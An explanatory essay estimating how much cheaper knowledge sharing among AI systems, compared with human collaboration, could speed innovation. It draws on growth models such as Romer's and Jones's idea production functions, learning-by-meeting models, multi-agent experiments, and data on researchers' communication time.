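# How much faster cheap communication between AI systems could make innovation, compared with human collaboration

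## What is being compared

Innovation means creating new ideas, such as methods, designs, theorems and recipes. Researchers build most new ideas from existing ones, so the pace of innovation depends partly on how easily they can share knowledge. People do this by talking, writing papers and training one another, which takes time and loses detail. Two copies of an AI model, by contrast, start with identical skills, and one can read everything the other wrote down while working. The question is how much faster innovation would go if researchers could share what they know as easily as AI systems can, and nothing else about them changed.

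Learning a technique from another laboratory can take people months of visits and failed attempts, even when part of it has been published. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) traced how a method for measuring sapphire passed from Moscow to Glasgow. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away, and designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Several other laboratories tried to match them, but none got past about 50 million until the summer of 1999. The method required hanging the crystal from a thread so that almost no vibration leaked away. The Moscow group's 1985 book mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, matters where the thread meets the crystal,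 but there are no words for exactly how much grease to use. The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in 1998, hosted a Moscow colleague for a week, failed for months, hosted him again, and measured a Q above 100 million in June 1999. They had learned to use fine silk and very short suspensions, and to keep adjusting the set-up for days when they would previously have accepted a repeated reading.

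Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing know-how. Western physicists also suspected that the Russian crystals were special, and the cold war had limited contact. Nature's editors called the significance of such hands-on knowledge "moot" in *A little knowledge* (2014). The year between the first visit and the first success is probably a better estimate of the time needed to pass on the technique than the full twenty years.

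If an AI agent (an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code runner) finds a comparable trick in software, every command, setting and failed run is in a log. A thousand copies of the model, with the same skills as the agent, can read that log within the same minute. They can still miss something, because the log omits whatever the agent didn't record and a copy can overlook the line that matters, but sharing the trick this way takes far less time and effort than a year of visits.

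### Ideas and the cost of moving them

Economists call a good nonrival when one person's use of it does not limit anyone else's. The Pythagorean theorem is nonrival, unlike a surgeon's afternoon. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. Once somebody had found the right proportions, any number of parents could use them.

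Something nonrival can still be expensive to acquire. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, the paper that put nonrival ideas at the centre of growth theory, contrasted a design with the ability to add. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it, whereas training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Romer therefore counted skills as rival. *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015), a post on the Growth Economics blog, objects that skills are nonrival, because a student who learns to solve differential equations takes nothing from the people who already can. The disagreement is mostly about where to draw the line between a skill and the person who has it. On either view, each person's training has its own cost. An AI model's skills are more like Romer's designs, because they are stored in a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone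 who holds the file can copy it for a tiny fraction of what the training cost.

Communication cost here means the time and money spent, the delay, and the content lost when one researcher passes knowledge to another. It does not include secrecy. Romer's *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years* stresses that nonrivalry is a fact about production, while excludability (whether an owner can keep others from using a thing) depends on rules that a society chooses. A firm can therefore keep knowledge secret even when it would be easy to share.

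Easier communication helps innovation largely through recombination, which means combining existing ideas into new ones, because researchers can only combine ideas they have come across. It can also widen knowledge spillovers, the benefits that one researcher's or firm's knowledge brings to others without their paying for it. And it adds to a group's collective knowledge, which is whatever its members know that the others can find and use. By that definition, the sapphire method was part of the Moscow group's collective knowledge in 1990 but not the whole field's, although a published book described some of it.

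### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for a large effect in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a firm in which every job is held by AI systems that can do basically anything a human can. Such a firm could copy its best engineer, including that engineer's judgment and tacit knowledge, or copy a whole team that works well together. It could also merge what the copies learn. A central model would send out smaller, specialised ("distilled") versions of itself and absorb their experience through written summaries, direct exchange of internal numerical states, or edits to its weights. People can't copy or merge their knowledge this way, so they spend years, sometimes decades, teaching one another.

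Patel draws his evidence from human history. He argues that clustering talent in cities and leading firms produces outsized benefits merely because knowledge flows slightly better there. He also quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains and attributes much of the difference in how innovative they are to how freely information spreads.

Taken as an argument that cheap sharing will greatly speed up innovation, this needs four premises:

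1. Innovation depends on exchange, so that researchers who learn more from one another have more new ideas.
2. Exchange between people is costly enough to hold innovation back.
3. Exchange between AI systems is cheap and loses little.
4. Nothing else binds: once sharing is cheap, no other scarce input or slow step keeps the pace down.

Patel argues for everything on this list except the claim that there are no other bottlenecks, and parts of his essay on firms count against that claim. He thinks a firm's internal planning would still need correction from market profits and losses, which arrive slowly. In a footnote, he suggests that forcing AI systems to put their thoughts into discrete symbols might be useful, because compression makes them pick out what matters. If so, lossless exchange is not always best. In the later *Questions about the Future of AI* (2025), he asks what the essay is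 missing, how soon such "hive minds" would follow the first human-level systems, and how much is lost when a problem is split among workers and none of them sees the whole.

Patel said he was "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. That probability applies to the whole picture, and the essay gives no figure for any speed-up. It also attributes the firms' advantage to the combination of "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer". A million AI engineers would probably produce more than a thousand human ones even if they never communicated, so an estimate of what sharing contributes has to exclude the effect of population size.

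### Two communities that differ in one respect

The comparison is between two hypothetical research communities of 1,000 members each. Their members have the same abilities and variety of training, think at the same speed, and work the same hours. Both communities use the same laboratories and computers, and start from the same stock of ideas under the same rules on patents and secrecy. They differ only in how easily members share knowledge, which is as hard in the first community as it is for people today and as easy in the second as it is for AI copies. Any difference in output therefore comes from communication. If the first community produces 100 new ideas a year and the second produces 150, easier sharing has multiplied research productivity by 1.5. In the standard equation for idea production, this multiplier, m, scales the number of new ideas produced by a given research effort and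 stock of existing ideas.

"The same hours" has to mean total hours, including reading, writing and meetings. Suppose members of the community where sharing takes more time spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week on those activities, and members of the other community spend one hour. The second group then has 39 hours for research, compared with the first group's 30. That is a gain of 30 percent before anyone has learned anything extra, and m should include this gain. The computing power that AI copies use to read one another's logs also has to come out of the same budget as the rest of their work.

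Well-known forecasts of AI-driven research do not try to hold these things equal. Tom Davidson, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, guesses that very advanced AI would raise the world's innovative effort more than 100-fold. About 20 million people work in research and development today, and he calculates that the chips used to train such a system could run billions of copies. Two billion copies doing research would be 100 times the present workforce, before he counts their greater speed and ability. His calculation has no term for communication and would give the same result if m were exactly 1, so anyone who cites the 100 as the payoff from AI systems pooling their knowledge is attributing to sharing an increase that comes from headcount.

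Other estimates include communication but don't separate it from other factors. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares an ordinary AI company of 4,000 staff with an automated one that has the same computing power but 200,000 workers, all world-class and 50 times as fast. Their best guess is that the automated company makes algorithmic progress about 20 times as quickly. They assume steeply diminishing returns to extra staff, so 50 times the workers produce only about 50^0.3, or 3.2, times the progress. Taken at face value, this leaves a factor of about six for speed and ability. According to a footnote, the 50-fold speed already allows for round-the-clock work and for AIs "being better at coordinating and sharing state", so the factor of six includes better communication, but m can't be recovered from the total.

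Experiments can also confuse the benefit of communication with the benefit of extra thinking. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that an agent team (several AI agents on one task that can read one another's results) beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal research test. It attributes the success of such teams mainly to their using enough tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. Single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so the 90.2 percent improvement reflects a good deal of extra thinking as well as communication.

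*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates the effect of communication from the effect of extra attempts, using another group's results on 14 pairings of models and question sets. A single run answered 67.0 percent of questions correctly. A majority vote among five copies' opening answers, taken before any copy had read another's, scored 74.7 percent, so the extra attempts added about 7.6 points. After the copies debated their answers, the score was 71.5 percent, so the debate lost 3.1 of those points. Comparing only the single run with the debate would make communication appear to add 4.5 points.

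In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), voting over independent answers scored 4.4 points higher than a single run. With a comparable amount of computing, debate scored 5.7 points higher than a single run, and a layered scheme in which models build on earlier models' answers scored 7.1 points higher. Communication therefore added 1.3 and 2.7 points over voting, less than the 4.4 points from extra computing. Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that single agents match or beat teams given an equal budget of thinking tokens.

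None of this shows that m is close to 1 for research. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every copy receives the same question and the same evidence, messages between them cannot add information about the answer. Researchers are useful to one another because they know different things. The method of these experiments still applies to research, where a team that communicates can be compared with one that uses the same resources but does not communicate.

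### Three meanings of "faster"

Even with the comparison fixed, "twice as fast" can mean different things, and the same m gives a different number for each.

Faster innovation can mean more ideas per year now. m measures this directly, so with an m of 2, a community that produced 100 ideas a year produces 200. AI companies often report something narrower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes the amount of code a researcher produces, the value of the researcher's work, and the progress of research and development as a whole, which also needs computing power. It roughly guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from the company's Mythos model. One plain reading, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*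 (2026), is that every technical employee got four hours' work out of each hour. Anthropic put the overall gain "well short of" twofold.

Faster innovation can also mean a higher long-run growth rate. A community with 5,000 ideas that adds 100 a year is growing by 2 percent, roughly the rate that Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives for the US economy over the past 150 years. If it doubles its output of ideas, growth rises to 4 percent. Economists call a lasting rise in the rate a growth effect. But if sustaining any given rate takes ever more effort as the stock of ideas grows, growth drifts back towards 2 percent, and the community stays permanently ahead of where it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. Davidson concedes to the sceptics that most new technologies, including computers and the internet, have had level effects.

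By a speed-up, forecasters of AI progress usually mean less time to a fixed goal. METR (2025) defined an acceleration as a typical year of progress from 2018–2024 happening every four months, a threefold speed-up. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers alone would need to reach the next milestone and divides this by the time needed with AI's help to get its "AI R&D progress multiplier". The two measures differ because METR's includes progress from more computing power, while the AI 2027 forecast assumes no increase in training compute. Either measure equals m only if finding ideas is the only thing that takes time. If a goal is ten years away, with six years of finding ideas and four of waiting for physical trials to finish, an m of 2 cuts the six years to three. The goal is then reached in seven years, 1.4 times as fast. With an infinite m, it would still take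 four years.

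## Choosing a model of how ideas are produced

If easier sharing gives a community more new ideas this year, its researchers start next year from a larger stock. The larger stock may help them, because they have more to build on. It may also hinder them, because they have already made the easy discoveries. Any estimate of a speed-up beyond the first year needs a model of how these two effects balance. Economists usually start from an equation they call the idea production function:

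dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

The left-hand side is the rate at which new ideas arrive. The terms on the right are:

- A, the stock of existing ideas. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists often infer A from total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.
- R, research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ, the returns to adding researchers at one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they have only 1.4 times as many, perhaps because some of them do the same work.
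- φ, the effect of past ideas on finding new ones. A positive φ means that past ideas help on balance, and a negative φ means that they get in the way.
- δ, research productivity, which covers everything else, including how easily researchers share what they know. Cheaper sharing multiplies δ by m.

In Romer's 1990 model, λ and φ both equal 1. Dividing the equation by A then gives a growth rate of δR, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year. Any m above 1 therefore has a growth effect. For example, if 1,000 researchers produce 2 percent growth and easier sharing triples their productivity, growth rises to 6 percent and stays there.

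The same equation also implies that growth should have risen with the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that data from industrialised countries contradict this prediction, and he modified Romer's model to fit them. In his version, φ is less than 1, so growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers is fixed, and steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

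### How much harder ideas have become to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known estimates of φ. It reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A 2017 version of the paper gives figures for the whole US economy. Research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Productivity growth has fallen by a little under half over the same period, so growth per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

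The quantity 1−φ measures this decline. When A rises by 1 percent, the growth from a given research effort falls by about (1−φ) percent. In Romer's model 1−φ is zero. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 3.4 in the 2017 version, and Jones (2021) puts it at about 3 in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. The examples below use 3.1, which makes φ equal to −2.1. At that value, after productivity doubles, the same researchers add less than a quarter as much to it each year as before.

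Estimates of 1−φ differ widely between industries. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate it at only 0.2. Research productivity fell by 7 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so each percentage gain in density made further gains only slightly harder. Seven of their eight estimates for crop yields lie between 2.5 and 7.2, and the other, for cotton, is negative.

All these figures measure new ideas by growth in output. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that growth also depends on things like regulation and market structure, so they count patents instead. Among US firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent typically got 2.6 percent more patents at the start of that period and 4.8 percent more at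 the end. The growth left over after accounting for firms' patents declined.

This seriously challenges a φ of −2.1, at least for ideas that firms patent, but it doesn't support Romer's φ of 1. With a φ of 0.5, for example, researchers have more new ideas each year as the stock of ideas grows, but the percentage growth they can sustain still falls. If φ is that high, easier sharing has a much larger long-run effect on the stock of ideas than the US growth figures suggest. The economy may not benefit, though. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from Goldschlag's think tank, the Economic Innovation Group, lists slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest among the possible reasons for weak growth.

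### If research effort grows on its own

The effect of m also depends on where research effort comes from. Suppose first that R grows at a rate n that has nothing to do with A, for instance because it follows population. Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = m δ R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Before sharing becomes cheaper, m is 1. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at the rate λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g, so steady growth is

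g = λn / (1−φ)

This formula does not contain m. When sharing first becomes easier, R and A have not yet changed, so growth jumps to m times its old rate. The denominator, A^(1−φ), then grows faster than the numerator, and growth falls. It returns to its old rate once A^(1−φ) is m times as large as it would have been. From then on, A stays m^(1/(1−φ)) times as large as it would have been, so easier sharing has a level effect.

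With m = 3, λ = 1, 1−φ = 3.1 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, growth jumps to 6 percent, then falls to 3.1 percent after ten years, 2.5 percent after twenty and 2.1 percent after fifty. Technology ends up 3^(1/3.1), or about 1.43, times as high as on the old path, a gain equal to about 18 years of growth at 2 percent.

A simpler calculation also gives 18 years. Tripling δ has the same effect on the equation as tripling R^λ, so the lead equals the time R^λ would have taken to triple, which is ln(m)/(λn) years with m = 3. Steady 2 percent growth in this example requires research effort to grow by 6.2 percent a year, and at that pace it triples in 18 years. US research effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, according to Bloom and colleagues, which would make the lead about 26 years. In a field where research effort doubles every year, the same m gives a lead of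 only 19 months.

The 43 percent figure is less certain than it looks because the estimates of 1−φ assume that λ is 1. Steady growth depends on λ/(1−φ), so the growth record determines only that ratio. If λ is 0.5, the same record implies that 1−φ is 1.55. An m of 3 then leaves technology about twice as high as it would have been, and 35 years ahead. Combining a λ of 0.5 with a 1−φ of 3.1 would underestimate the gain, because the 3.1 assumes a λ of 1.

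### If research effort is fixed

The two hypothetical communities compared earlier each have a constant 1,000 members, so R is fixed and only A changes on the right-hand side of the equation. At every level of A, the community with easier sharing adds ideas m times as fast, so it reaches each level of technology in 1/m of the time, whatever λ and φ are.

Starting from 2 percent growth with a φ of −2.1, a fixed group of researchers needs about 122 years to double the level of technology, because growth keeps slowing. With an m of 3, it needs 41 years. When research effort grows on its own, the same m cuts the doubling time only from 35 years to 20, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Much of the progress in that case comes from extra researchers, and easier sharing doesn't make them arrive sooner.

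A community can reach a given level three times as fast as another and still be only modestly ahead on any given date. In the fixed-effort example, the community with easier sharing is never more than 43 percent ahead. The other community takes a long time to close even that gap because its progress has slowed so much.

Human research could move towards this case. Jones attributes about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes more than 80 percent to rising education, better allocation of talent and a growing share of people in research, and thinks growth could slow markedly as these gains run out. A given m is worth more years of progress when research effort grows more slowly.

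### If better technology supplies more research

Research effort can also depend on A. If AI systems do the research and A measures how good AI technology is, each advance increases research effort. In the simplest version, R is proportional to A, so the right-hand side of the equation is proportional to m A^(λ+φ), and the growth rate of A is proportional to m A^(λ+φ−1).

As A rises, growth accelerates if λ+φ is greater than 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and slows down if it is less than 1. Because m is not part of the exponent, easier sharing can't turn a slowdown into an acceleration, but it makes everything happen in 1/m of the time, including any acceleration that would have happened anyway.

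In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy simplifies a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones into an example with robot inventors. Each step up a scale of technology takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before, but lets the economy build ten times as many robots. If one step takes 100 years, the next takes 20 and the one after that takes 4. An m of 3 would shorten these to about 33, 7 and 1.3 years. If each step instead yields only 1.5 times as many robots, the steps take 100, 133 and 178 years, and an m of 3 cuts them to 33, 44 and 59. Progress is then three times as fast throughout but still slows down. Clancy adds that even the tenfold version accelerates only if robots can do every essential task.

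Whether research would accelerate depends on the technology, because estimates of φ vary. If λ is 1, the estimate for the whole US economy gives a λ+φ of −1.1, far too low for acceleration. The estimate for computer chips gives 1.8, so chip research would accelerate if research effort rose in proportion to chip density.

Easier sharing would matter more if it changed λ or φ as well as δ. Suppose λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.3, which add up to 0.9. If researchers duplicated less work because they could see what others were doing, and λ rose to 0.8, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

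φ may depend on communication too. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors are getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. His explanation is that people have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. If φ is low partly because people take so long to absorb what others already know, it would be higher for researchers who could absorb it immediately. A higher φ raises the long-run growth rate even when research effort grows on its own. In the example with 2 percent growth, raising φ from −2.1 to −1 would raise long-run growth to 3.1 percent. It is unclear how much of the measured decline in research productivity comes from this learning burden, because the figures would be the same if the easy discoveries were running out.

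### Models in which people learn by meeting

The idea production function has a single stock of ideas that every researcher can draw on. In another group of models, individuals know different things and learn when they meet. These models look well suited to a question about communication, since how often people learn from one another is one of their basic parameters.

In the simplest version, each person has a level of productivity. People meet at random, and the less productive person can catch up with the other. *Dancing with the Stars* (Akcigit, Caicedo and colleagues, 2025) shows that long-run growth then equals the meeting rate multiplied by θ, which describes how productivity is distributed. The share of people with productivity above a high level z falls in proportion to z^(−1/θ), so a larger θ means that more people are far above average.

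The reason is that almost everyone a top performer meets is less productive, so the number of people above any very high level grows at the meeting rate. Given the shape of the distribution, the level that only one person in a million exceeds then rises at θ times the meeting rate. With a θ of 0.5, one meeting every 25 years is enough for 2 percent growth. Three times as many meetings give permanent growth of 6 percent.

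Three well-known models differ in what they imply about the meeting rate:

- In Robert Lucas's 2009 model, people learn from others in a population of overlapping generations. More frequent meetings raise long-run growth.
- Lucas and Benjamin Moll (2014) let people divide their time between producing and looking for others to learn from. The meeting rate again has a growth effect, but it now depends on how people choose to spend their time.
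- In Francisco Buera and Ezra Oberfield's 2020 model, a new idea combines something learned from another person with an original contribution, and the borrowed part has diminishing returns. More frequent learning raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth. The equation for the stock of knowledge has the same form as the idea production function with a φ between 0 and 1.

The growth effect in the two Lucas models depends on a distribution with no upper limit. However much people have learned, somebody is always far enough ahead to teach them more. In a real group, the limit is what the best member knows. Suppose one person in a community of 1,000 knows the best method, and each member learns from one randomly chosen colleague a year. The method reaches half the community in about seven years and nearly everyone in about 14. If meetings become 1,000 times as frequent, it reaches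 nearly everyone in five days. After that, members have nothing to learn from one another until somebody discovers something new. AI copies that read all of one another's logs would have almost nothing left to learn from one another, so multiplying their meeting rate by θ would give a growth rate that is far too high.

### A test with patent data

Akcigit and colleagues add discovery to a model of this kind and fit it to European patent records from 1977 to 2010. Inventors in their model learn from more productive teammates and from an outside source, which represents reading, experience and individual discovery. Meeting others takes resources, and inventors choose how often to do it.

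In the fitted model, growth is 2.50 percent a year. If inventors stop learning from one another, it drops to 0.24 percent. If they lose the outside source instead, it drops to 1.51 percent, or to 1.87 percent when they can partly compensate by meeting more often.

The paper also estimates what would happen if US inventors interacted as much as German ones. The average cost of interacting would fall by 22 percent, inventors would meet 35 percent more often, and US growth would rise from 2.74 to 3.21 percent a year, an increase of 17 percent. This is probably the closest this literature comes to a direct estimate of the effect of cheaper communication. The 17 percent increase in growth can serve as a rough m of 1.17, whereas the 35 percent counts meetings rather than ideas.

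The data provide less evidence that the increase would be permanent. That result follows from the model's assumptions that the number of researchers is fixed, the outside source keeps pace with inventors' own knowledge, and the distribution of productivity has no upper limit. The patent record is consistent with the last assumption, since citations to the top 0.1 percent of patents thin out at about the rate the model predicts, but it can't show that the pattern continues forever. The evidence that inventors learn from better colleagues is also a correlation, although it holds up in comparisons of each inventor with their own earlier record.

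If m is 1.17 in the idea production function, research effort grows on its own, and 1−φ is 3.1, US technology ends up 5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect is much larger at the growth rates in *Dancing with the Stars*, which make the economy 26 percent larger after 50 years and 58 percent larger after 100.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses a similar model to study the loss of contact between novices and experts when AI takes over the entry-level tasks through which novices learn. In the model, permanently automating 5 to 30 percent of those tasks lowers long-run growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. If new junior jobs appear after 20 years, long-run growth recovers, but the economy permanently has less know-how. A temporary change in the meeting rate therefore has only a level effect, even in a model where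 a permanent change has a growth effect.

### Which model to use

The table shows the effect of raising m from 1 to 3 under each set of assumptions, starting from 2 percent growth. For learning by meeting, the meeting rate triples instead of m.

| Model | Growth after the change | Years for technology to double, before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer's equation, fixed research effort | stays at 6% | 35 and 12 | 3.0 |
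| φ = −2.1, research effort grows 6.2% a year | 6%, falling back to 2% | 35 and 20 | 1.7 |
| φ = −2.1, fixed research effort | 6%, falling towards zero | 122 and 41 | 3.0 |
| λ = 1, φ = 0.5, research effort proportional to A | 6%, then accelerating | 29 and 10 | 3.0 |
| Learning by meeting, no upper limit | stays at 6% | 35 and 12 | 3.0 |

For an economy in which people do the research, Jones's version with growing research effort has the strongest support. It accounts for why growth did not rise over nearly a century in which research effort rose 23-fold. The evidence from patents leaves the size of φ uncertain, but it does not cast doubt on the failure of growth to keep up with research effort. Romer's equation would greatly overstate the gain here. With an m of 3, it puts technology after 50 years at about seven times its level on the old path, while Jones's version puts it at 1.4 times.

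Good evidence on individual inventors supports models of learning by meeting. These models are reasonable for estimating the effects of a modest change, such as a 20% fall in the cost of working together, but poor for estimating the effects of nearly free sharing, which would quickly use up the differences in knowledge that drive growth in the models.

The fixed-effort version is the right one for the two communities of 1,000, because the comparison holds research effort equal and constant. The speed-up in reaching any level of technology by research alone is then also m, which can be calculated without knowing φ. The same is true of AI research that supplies its own research effort, provided that nothing else contributing to progress grows on a schedule independent of the research. If a company's computing power grows every year regardless of what its researchers discover, for example, easier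 sharing speeds up progress towards its goals by a factor smaller than m.

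## What it costs people to share knowledge

All of these models take m as given. Estimating it starts with measuring the burden of sharing knowledge today, because a small burden would leave little to reduce. That burden consists of the time researchers spend meeting, reading, writing and reviewing; the delay before others can use a discovery; the content that gets lost; and the years newcomers spend in training.

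### Hours spent communicating

People are poor judges of how they spend their time, so observation is better evidence than surveys. In *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information* (Halbert and Ackoff, 1959), trained observers checked on American industrial chemists at two random moments a day for nine days. The chemists were communicating in 44 percent of about 18,000 observations. Scientific communication took 33.4 percent of the day and business communication 10.4 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for using equipment and 6 percent for thinking or planning alone.

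The useful figure for estimating m is communication's share of research time, because making knowledge easier to share doesn't reduce the time spent on other activities. The chemists spent 75.4 percent of the day on scientific work, excluding business communication, social time and miscellaneous activities. Scientific communication took 33.4 percent of the day, or 44 percent of the time spent on scientific work. Across groups, it ranged from 15.7 to 61.4 percent of the day.

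*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers, who reported spending about 12 percent of their week on communication and meetings, 5 percent on reviewing code and 11 percent on writing it. Communication, meetings and review together take 17 percent of the week. Sharing knowledge probably takes a larger share of research time, because the 17 percent leaves out documentation and mentoring, and the week includes customer support and compliance work. If coding, debugging and design are the only other work counted as research, the share is 17 points out of 43, or 40 percent. Only 8 percent of invited developers completed the survey, which ran during a company-wide security push.

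Meetings alone can take about a quarter of an eight-hour workday, before any reading or writing. *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) found that developers and testers spent about two hours a day in scheduled and unscheduled meetings, and managers spent more than twice as long.

Some published percentages of working time can be mistaken for the share spent communicating. Allard, Levine and Tenopir (2008), in *Design Engineers and Technical Professionals at Work*, shadowed 103 engineers at six firms in the United States and India and classed 25.6 percent of their minutes as "information events". Using software, including design programs and word processors, accounted for 73 to 92 percent of those minutes, depending on the firm, and the researchers recorded meetings, calls and email separately. Subtracting coding time from the working week doesn't give communication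 time either. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys in which active coding takes only 11 to 16 percent of developers' time, but debugging and operational work fill much of the rest.

Figures for academics are weaker. American professors expect to spend about 20 hours a week on research, 7 on raising funds and 24 on everything else, according to *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022). The numbers come from a survey that Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) describe in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*. The survey counts supervising others as research and doesn't separate talking and reading from working alone. *Viral Science* reports a common belief that scientists spend up to a quarter of their working time searching for and reading papers, but gives no measurement. In a study by the anthropologist John Ziker, professors spent 17 percent of their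 time in meetings and 13 percent on email. He followed just 16 volunteers at one university, according to Pacific Standard's *What Do College Professors Do All Day?*, and the percentages cover all their work, not just research.

Peer review takes little of researchers' time. *A billion-dollar donation* estimates that reviewers spend about 6 hours on each review and spent 131 million hours reviewing in 2020. That is less than seven hours a year for each of the 20 million research workers in Davidson's calculation. Academics do most of this work, but even a professor who reviews ten papers a year spends about 60 hours on them, little more than one of the 50-hour weeks that Myers and colleagues report.

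A share of 0.4 is a reasonable central estimate, with a range from about 0.17 to 0.6. The best support for it comes from the observations of chemists, but their working conditions were also the least like today's.

### Delay and loss

Researchers can wait years for knowledge, even when the wait takes up none of their working time. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the wait by the most common gap between a scientific paper and the papers that cite it. The gap averages three years both between universities and between universities and firms. Between firms, it is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures overstate how long people take to learn of a result, because they include the time the citing researchers took to finish and publish their own work.

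A delay does more damage when the field is moving faster. If the stock of ideas grows by 2 percent a year, researchers whose knowledge is three years old are missing about 6 percent of it. If the stock doubles every year, they are missing seven-eighths of it.

Researchers sometimes find a paper too late for it to help their project. Lercher (2010), in *Efficiency of scientific communication*, uses the term "late finds" for publications that would have been useful if the researchers had found them when the project began. A research group can track this problem by counting its late finds, but the count leaves out useful papers the group never finds.

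Conversation is quick, but it conveys little information per second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages by recording ten native speakers of each as they read 15 short texts aloud. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains that speakers of some languages produce more syllables per second, but each syllable carries less information, so every language conveys about 39 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Coupé's team measured the information in each syllable by how predictable it was from the one before it. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, instead used a language model to predict each word in real conversations from the preceding half-minute or so. Speech is easier to predict with that much context, and they estimate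 about 13 bits per second.

At these rates, an hour of talk carries roughly 6 to 18 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. The speakers in Bergey and DeDeo's recordings spoke about 3.3 words a second. At that speed, reading a 100,000-word laboratory notebook aloud would take the speaker and every listener about eight and a half hours. Bits measure how unpredictable the words are, which has little to do with their value. For example, one sentence about how much grease to put on a thread may be more useful to a physicist than the rest of the notebook.

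People may also be unable to put into words much of what they know how to do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses, but express only about 10 bits per second in their behaviour. Critics object that the lower figure applies to deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement. If they are right, skilled experimenters do a great deal with their hands that they can't describe.

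A practical measure for this kind of know-how is how long a competent outsider takes to reproduce the result, such as the year that the Glasgow group needed for sapphire. The know-how includes the reasons for technical choices as well as manual skill. Allard and colleagues review earlier studies which found that engineers' archives document technical solutions much better than the reasons for choosing them. Anyone who needs the reasons usually has to ask a colleague, and the answer is lost if that colleague has left or forgotten.

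### Why everyone can't talk to everyone

In a group of n people, each person can talk to n−1 others. Multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is n(n−1)/2. That is 45 in a group of 10 and 499,500 in a community of 1,000. If everyone spent five minutes a week with everyone else, each person would need 45 minutes a week in the group of 10 and 83 hours a week in the community of 1,000.

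Writing saves the author time, because one document can serve any number of readers, but each reader still has to read it. If everyone in a group of 1,000 people wrote a weekly report that took ten minutes to read, keeping up would take each of them 166 of the 168 hours in the week. People therefore ignore most of what their colleagues know and rely on the way the group is organised to get the parts that matter.

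In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits how far people specialise. Adam Smith had emphasised a different limit, the size of the market. In Becker and Murphy's model, each member of a larger team can concentrate on a narrower task, which raises output per member, but the team costs more to coordinate. The best team size is where one more member would add as much to coordination costs as to output.

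A made-up example shows why this matters for m. Suppose that each member of a team of n people produces √n units and loses 0.05n units to coordination. Net output per member is then highest in a team of 100, where each member produces 10 units and loses 5, leaving 5. If the loss falls to 0.025n and the team stays the same size, each member is left with 7.5 units. But the best team size is now 400, which leaves each member with 10. Half of the gain comes from reorganising. The square root is an arbitrary choice, so these numbers don't describe real research teams, but an estimate that assumes today's teams and job descriptions will miss this kind of gain.

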